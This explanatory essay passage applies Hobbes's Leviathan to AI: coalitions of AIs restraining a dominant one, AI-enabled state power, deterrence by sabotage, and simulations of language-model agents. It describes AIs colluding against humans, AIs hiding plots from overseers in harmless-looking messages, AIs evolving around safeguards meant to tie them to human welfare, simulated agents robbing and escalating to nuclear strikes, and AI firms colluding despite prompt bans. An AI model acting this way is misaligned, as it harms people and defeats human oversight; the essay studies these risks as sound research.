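Hendrycks returned to the idea in the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), where he defines a Leviathan more broadly, as a powerful entity that can control or influence others, such as a government or a peacekeeping mission. This definition is closer to Hobbes's sovereign than to Boehm's band of equals. He still suggests that some form of AI Leviathan could restrain selfish AIs, because humans alone may lack the power to do it.

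The textbook illustrates the benefit with payoffs adapted from the psychologist Steven Pinker, but the numbers do not quite fit the argument. With a Leviathan, mutual peace is worth 5 to each side, and penalties make peace the better choice whatever the rival does. Without one, mutual peace is worth 105, including 100 of profit, and defeating a peaceful rival is worth only 10. This is an assurance game, in which a side should keep the peace if it thinks the chance of attack is below about 66%. Two sides that trusted each other would do far better without the Leviathan. If mutual peace were worth 5 in both cases, the game without a Leviathan would be a prisoner's dilemma and the illustration would work.

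### Whether the coalition could keep order

Hobbes would probably have doubted that such a coalition could last. He rejected alliances whose members each follow their own judgment, and his sovereign holds the kind of power that a reverse dominance hierarchy exists to prevent. Without a final judge, two members can each accuse the other of exploitation, and the rest have to agree on whom to punish. But a coalition has the advantage of not binding everyone to a single ruler's mistakes or bad goals.

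Hendrycks acknowledges that the coalition works only while no AI is stronger than all the others combined, and he notes that power, like wealth, often ends up in very few hands. Two AIs with 30% of the power each can together outweigh a third with 40%, but two with 20% each cannot outweigh one with 60%.

Even in the first case, the coalition is fragile because it needs both of the weaker AIs, since the strongest outweighs either one alone. The strongest could also offer one of them a share of the spoils, and together they would hold 70% against the third. A coalition with more members is safer. If one AI has 28% and four others have 18% each, any two of the four together outweigh the strongest.

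Uneven growth could also destabilize the coalition. An AI with 40% of the power needs to grow by only half to match all the others combined, if they don't grow. The others can foresee this, so they have a reason to attack while they still have the advantage. The leading AI can foresee that attack and may strike first. Unless the members can agree on limits to growth and verify that everyone keeps to them, the coalition can recreate the Hobbesian trap it was meant to remove.

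Whoever does the punishing also takes losses. Suppose that each of the two weaker AIs would lose 3 units if the strongest came to dominate and 1 unit by resisting, and that resistance succeeds only if both take part. An AI that resists alone loses 4, and one that does nothing loses 3. An AI should therefore resist only if it thinks the chance that its partner will join in is above a third. If resisting takes 2 units instead of 1, the chance has to be above two thirds. Forming the coalition is thus itself an assurance game, and it requires some of the trust that the coalition was meant to supply. In a group with more members than it needs to win, each member would also prefer to leave the fighting to the rest.

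Hobbes's sovereign has less of this problem because it already commands a force. Boehm's foragers limited the burden of punishment by starting with ridicule and disobedience, and killed a would-be ruler only as a last resort. AIs could similarly refuse to trade with an offender or lend it computing power, but this works only if the offender needs their trade or computing power.

### Whether it would protect humans

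A coalition of AIs strong enough to restrain a dangerous AI could also be strong enough to overpower humanity. Hendrycks admits that collusion against humans would be catastrophic, though he thinks a group of AIs with differing goals would plausibly be less dangerous than one powerful AI.

In the textbook, Hendrycks writes that collusion is more likely when the AIs are few and similar, can communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others have done, and have a plan that can succeed even if some drop out. Most of these conditions would also help AIs police each other. The main exceptions are being few and similar, because a coalition can have many members with conflicting goals and still agree to stop any one of them from taking over. A large and varied membership is therefore the most promising safeguard against collusion, but it makes it harder for members to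 agree on who has offended and easier for each to leave the punishing to others.

Some people doubt that AIs could collude so easily. An AI owned by one company normally couldn't inspect the code of another company's AI, while each company could inspect its own. Most ways for AIs to build trust would also help their overseers. If AIs plotted by email, for example, a human could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. This is a good reason not to assume that all AIs would side together, but it also counts against the coalition, because its members couldn't verify each other's intentions either. Giving AIs shared channels that humans can read would help with both problems as long as humans understand the messages, but AIs much more capable than their overseers might be able to hide a plot in messages that look harmless.

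More fundamentally, humans may have little to offer in return for protection. Hendrycks wants a relationship like that between corals and the algae living inside them. The coral provides shelter and raw materials, and the algae can pass on up to 90% of the organic material they make. But advanced AIs could probably work more efficiently without humans. He suggests designing them so that they cannot function properly unless humans are doing well, but expects AIs to evolve a way around this eventually. A coalition that did not need humans would lack the reason Hobbes gave for rulers to look after their subjects.

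### Order without a monopoly on force

Some people doubt that capable AIs would need a Leviathan. Small human groups often keep order through norms and reputation, with no single enforcer. These methods weaken in large societies, perhaps because people can keep track of only so many others, a limit AIs might not have. A middle position is that one authority should use force only to protect property and enforce contracts, leaving markets to coordinate everything else.

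Hendrycks warns that reputation has its own dangers, since AIs could extort favours by threatening each other's reputations, or cooperate out of fear of an AI known to be ruthless. Reputation also deters only those who expect to need others in future, and an AI that could seize lasting control in one move would no longer need a good reputation. Norms and reputation could therefore settle many everyday disputes among AIs, but they are least useful against the attack that Hendrycks's coalition is meant to stop.

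### The state as Leviathan

Human governments already act as Leviathans, and AI could make them either too strong or too weak. In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond imagines that everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothes. Society could adopt new privacy norms, protect itself with thicker walls and lead underwear, or ban the glasses and set up an inspectorate to punish people who use them. Simply agreeing not to use them would fail, because each person gains by using them whatever others do.

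The glasses stand for AI, which can already detect people's bodies from the way they disturb Wi-Fi signals. Hammond expects few people to misuse AI seriously, but a few can change the rules for everyone, as 19 terrorists did for air travel in 2001. He fears that liberal democracy could be replaced by a global surveillance system, which he also calls an "AI Leviathan", or that the state could collapse. He prefers to speed up defensive technology, which reduces how much punishment is needed to keep order, as do the shelters and backups that reduce a first-strike advantage. But defensive technology may not arrive in time if the means of attack spread faster.

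*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) develops this dilemma using a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In this framework, free societies occupy a narrow corridor between a "despotic Leviathan", a state that crushes society, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

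Cheap monitoring could make punishment almost certain, so a sovereign could deter attacks with smaller penalties. But many laws are tolerable only because officials do not always enforce them. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do. Perfect enforcement of every such rule would be oppressive. AGI could also help private groups hide money and identities from the state, or organise well enough to compete with it. And it could help people make self-enforcing agreements, which would ease the commitment problem without a sovereign, at least where software controls what is at stake.

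Bullock and colleagues also cite research suggesting that factory employment helped democracy spread by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If AGI replaced most workers, citizens would lose much of that leverage. A government that no longer needed its people's labour would be in a similar position to a coalition of AIs that no longer needed humans.

### Sabotage instead of a sovereign

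Hendrycks's later proposal for rival states does without a common power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through covert interference and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Because each state expects this response, none makes the attempt. As in Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy, those who would lose out stop anyone from taking control.

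The three authors want states to make clear how they would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections could also show that a project was not a bid for dominance. These measures matter because sabotage is itself a preventive attack, and a state that mistakes ordinary research for a bid for dominance could start the conflict that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent. The doubts that Rendall and colleagues raise about attacks on AI programmes also make that threat less believable.

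The threat of sabotage also has to be more reliable as the prize grows. In Tan's example, deployment costs 10 units and has a 50% chance of winning a prize of 60. Assuming that someone will deploy in any case, sabotage removes the incentive to race only if it succeeds more than two thirds of the time. If the prize is 600, it has to succeed about 97% of the time. A state that expected to gain that much would have reason to hide its project or move it underground, and its rivals would then have reason to strike before it did.

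## Simulations of AI agents with and without an enforcer

In simulations, researchers put AI agents in an artificial world and record what they do, rather than working out what rational players would do, as theorists do in the models above. The researchers still choose the world, just as the theorists choose the payoffs.

*Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, models the state of nature as an assurance game between programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Ordinary learning programs often fail to cooperate in this game because each one's rewards depend on the actions of others that are still learning too. Long's agents learned to cooperate when he let them take account of how their opponents learn and vote by majority for a sovereign that altered their rewards.

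The sovereign had an easy task because the simulated agents pursued only reward, so anyone who could rewrite their rewards could control them. A government, or Hendrycks's coalition, would first have to catch and overpower an offender.

### Nine agents and a ruler

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated nine language-model agents, programs in which a language model, here OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, chooses actions in an environment. Each agent started with 2 units of food and 10 of land and ate 1 unit of food a day. Every day an agent could farm, offer a trade, rob another agent or make a gift, though none ever made one. The victim could fight back, or concede and become the robber's subordinate in return for protection. Each agent's memory held the last 30 events it had taken part in.

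In all four runs with the standard settings, all agents ended up under one ruler. In one of these runs, robbery made up more than 60% of actions at first, and a single ruler emerged on day 21. Dai and colleagues then compared behaviour before and after a single ruler emerged, using all 85 of their runs, including those with altered settings.

| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
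|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Accepted trades | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Once there was a ruler, robbery almost disappeared and trade grew, but agents did not become more willing to accept offers. They accepted about 33% of offers before there was a ruler and about 30% afterwards. Each society was compared only with itself before it had a ruler. Without matching runs in which agents could not submit to anyone, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from having a ruler and how much from experience.

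The longer the agents' memories, the sooner they came under one ruler (correlation −0.38). When Dai and colleagues cut memory to a single day, the agents took more than 90 days on average to come under one ruler, and sometimes never did. Agents that forgot their defeats kept fighting until they ran out of resources. Wiping an agent's memory whenever it became a ruler or a subordinate reduced robbery but delayed the arrival of a single ruler from day 21 to day 36.

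Dai and colleagues also varied how predictable the agents were, using a setting that restricts the model to its most likely words. At 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agents only robbed and resisted. In general, more predictable agents took longer to come under one ruler or never did. The least predictable agents invented actions such as "party" and "inherit". The results for the predictable agents fit poorly with Hobbes's view that reason leads people out of the state of nature. Dai and colleagues had written the prompts so that the most likely answer would also be the most rational one, so the agents that stayed in the state of nature were the ones meant to be the most rational.

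Changing the agents' aggressiveness, greed or number (from 5 to 15) made little difference. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the result is robust. It could also mean that the result came from the rules, which stayed the same throughout.

### What the rules built in

Concessions were permanent, so an agent that had submitted could not leave or choose another ruler. If its ruler submitted to another agent, the ruler's subordinates also came under that agent. The number of independent groups could therefore fall but never rise. Nine agents come under one ruler after eight concessions, and this will eventually happen as long as the remaining leaders have some chance of conceding to one another.

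The prompt also steered agents towards conceding by stating that an agent with a run of defeats was unlikely to win the next fight. But the odds depended only on the two agents' strengths, which were fixed and mostly similar. An agent with a strength of 0.9 would beat one with a strength of 0.5 only about 60% of the time, and an agent would lose three fights in a row to an equally strong opponent one time in eight. Many agents may therefore have submitted because they mistook bad luck for weakness.

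The design also partly explains why there was less resistance, since subordinates could not refuse a robbery by their superior or take any action against it. They could still have robbed each other, so the rules do not fully explain why robbery fell. But subordinates were told in the prompt that their superior would punish offenders, even though punishment was not one of the four available actions. A ruler could at most rob the offender. The experiment therefore shows how GPT-3.5 agents behave when they are told they have a protector, but provides little evidence about whether the protector's force kept the peace.

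The ruler in these runs resembles Hobbes's sovereign by conquest, since the agents had no way to set one up by mutual covenant.

### Fear or gain

In a Hobbesian trap, agents attack because they fear being attacked. *Artificial Leviathan* gave its agents all three of Hobbes's causes of quarrel by prompting them to want more than they needed, to value status above survival and to be suspicious of strangers. A robbery alone is therefore not enough to tell which of the three caused it. The prompts also warned that trading partners might cheat, although the software carried out every trade that both sides had accepted.

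Most of the evidence suggests that agents robbed for gain. Ten units of land produced 5 units of food on an average day of farming, five times what an agent ate, so few agents can have needed to rob at the start to survive. Robbing first also gave little protection, because a victim that had lost food or land could fight just as well the next day. The robber became safer only if the victim conceded. Agents robbed again sooner if their victim had not resisted, as they would if they wanted easy profit. In one example from the logs, an agent planned a robbery to gain land and raise its social position.

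A better test would give agents reliable information that a particular neighbour will not rob them. Agents that robbed out of fear should then leave that neighbour alone, while agents that robbed for gain should keep robbing it.

### Dilemmas with newer models

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating fear from gain in *GT-HARMBENCH*, because they tested models on both prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 assurance games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Fifteen language models, most from 2025, played each scenario once against copies of themselves, without communicating.

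Both sides chose what was best for them jointly in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of the assurance games. Purely self-interested players would never do so in a prisoner's dilemma, and would always do so in an assurance game if they trusted each other. These figures are averages across models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
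| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as theory predicts for a self-interested player that trusts its partner. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did worse in the assurance game. Greed cannot explain this, because a player in that game loses nothing by cooperating if the other side cooperates too. The cause could be distrust or a general preference for the safe option, which in many assurance games means staying out of a joint effort rather than attacking anyone. Asking the models to estimate the probability that the other side would cooperate would help distinguish these explanations.

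The choices also depended heavily on wording. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models made the self-interested choice 91% of the time on average. Playing against a copy also inflated the scores, which were 6 points lower on average when different models played each other.

Cobben and colleagues then tested six of the models with possible remedies described in the prompts. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side helped most, raising the share of jointly best outcomes by 31 percentage points from 62%. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. The mediator had no power to punish, so this seems to suggest that reassurance works better than force, although language models may simply treat a recommendation in a prompt as an instruction.

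Reassurance made conflict more common in chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to back down and both suffer badly if neither does. Both sides stood firm in 6% of cases without any remedy, 26% when they could exchange messages and 38% with contracts. The rate rose because models often stood firm when they expected the other side to give way. Promising peace helps when an opponent is acting out of fear, but can encourage one that is looking for an advantage.

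### First strikes in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, with no authority above them. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

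The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave in or withdrew. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts sped up when both sides found each other's threats credible. All-out nuclear attacks occurred rarely. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. In the games with a deadline, it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. This resembles the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a known last round removes the reason for restraint.

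Payne reports that one model showed "willingness to launch first strikes when perceiving vulnerability". This could mean the model struck because it felt exposed, as in a Hobbesian trap, or because its rival looked exposed and it saw an opportunity. One of the seven scenarios was about fear of a first strike, but the 21 games averaged only three per scenario, too few to isolate the effect of that fear. Every game also ended with a winner and a loser. If the models saw the contest that way, they could not both prefer mutual peace, and they had a reason to escalate even without fear.

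### Rules in prompts and rules with penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words more directly, in a simulated market. Two AI-run firms repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. They could not talk to each other, but they could raise their profits at customers' expense by each taking over one product. The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each with a copy of itself and with each of the others, with 90 runs under each of three sets of rules.

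With no rules against collusion, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. A written ban in the prompt lowered this only to 44%, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Under the third set of rules, a program checked for signs that the firms were dividing the market. It issued warnings, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and finally suspensions. Severe collusion fell to 6% of runs.

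The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run, so knowing that penalties existed was not enough to keep the firms honest. Every round, the program also told the firms what it was monitoring, where they stood and how to recover. Some of the improvement may have come from this guidance, and runs with the notices but without the fines would show how much. The program looked for collusion using two of the statistics that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to measure it, and they acknowledge that firms might learn to stay below the thresholds without competing any harder.

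Collusion is a form of cooperation, so the enforcer was breaking up cooperation between the firms to protect their customers. The experiment is therefore more relevant to the worry that AIs might collude against humans than to the Hobbesian trap. The firms could not attack each other or the enforcer.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes replacing a central ruler with code that enforces the rules. In its "Separation of Power" model, agents make the rules, software carries them out and humans judge disputes. Agents with different owners would debate and vote on rules, which would become smart contracts (programs that run automatically on a public blockchain). Each agent would put down a deposit and lose it for breaking the rules, and its human owner would bear the loss.

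Such code can take only what an agent has deposited. If breaking a rule earns 100 units and the system catches half of all offenders, the deposit must exceed 200 units to deter them. An owner willing to lose the deposit can still do damage until the system catches the agent. The design also partly keeps a sovereign, because a panel of at least five people can freeze agents, order sanctions and amend the constitution, while agents cannot change the basic rules. Ruan and Zhang accept that nothing else in the system would stop the panel and most of the agents if they turned bad together.

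Ruan and Zhang published the design in April 2026, before they had finished the experiments. They planned 40 runs, each with 200 agents sharing a limited pool of resources over 200 rounds. Ten runs would have no rules, ten would have rules in prompts, and ten would have rules in code. The last ten would add financial incentives and simulated human judges, to separate the effect of putting rules into code from the effect of penalties. They predict that agents will complete fewer than 40% of project milestones without any rules and more than 80% under the full system. The simulated judges follow fixed decision rules, so they will be more consistent than real ones.

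### Communities already running

Some communities of AI agents exist outside the laboratory, such as Moltbook, a social network where agents post and reply to one another. Observers of such a community can study many agents with different owners over a long period, and see disputes and alliances that no experimenter wrote into a prompt. They might find out whether agents punish cheats without being told to, or whether an agent's reputation affects how others treat it.

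It is harder to learn from simulations of AI agents what happens without a common power, because the platform's operator can usually remove an agent or change the rules. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) include shared rules in their definition of an agent society, along with individual goals, autonomy, and large numbers of agents in lasting contact. By that definition, a state of nature is not a society. They argue that no existing system fully has all four properties.

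An observer also cannot easily tell whether a hostile post reflects the agent's own reasoning or its owner's instructions. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about trading programs, which form a society of firms rather than of agents if they only carry out their firms' strategies. And agents on a discussion site normally cannot disable one another, so there is no first-strike advantage and little reason to attack out of fear.

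Changes to a platform's rules could provide better evidence. If an operator introduced penalties in only some parts of a site, researchers could compare those parts with the rest while the same kinds of agents went about their usual activity. Lee and colleagues recommend building test societies in which researchers can directly adjust such things as how often the platform audits its agents. To test the Hobbesian trap, those societies would also have to let agents do each other lasting harm, and let researchers vary how much an agent gains by acting first.
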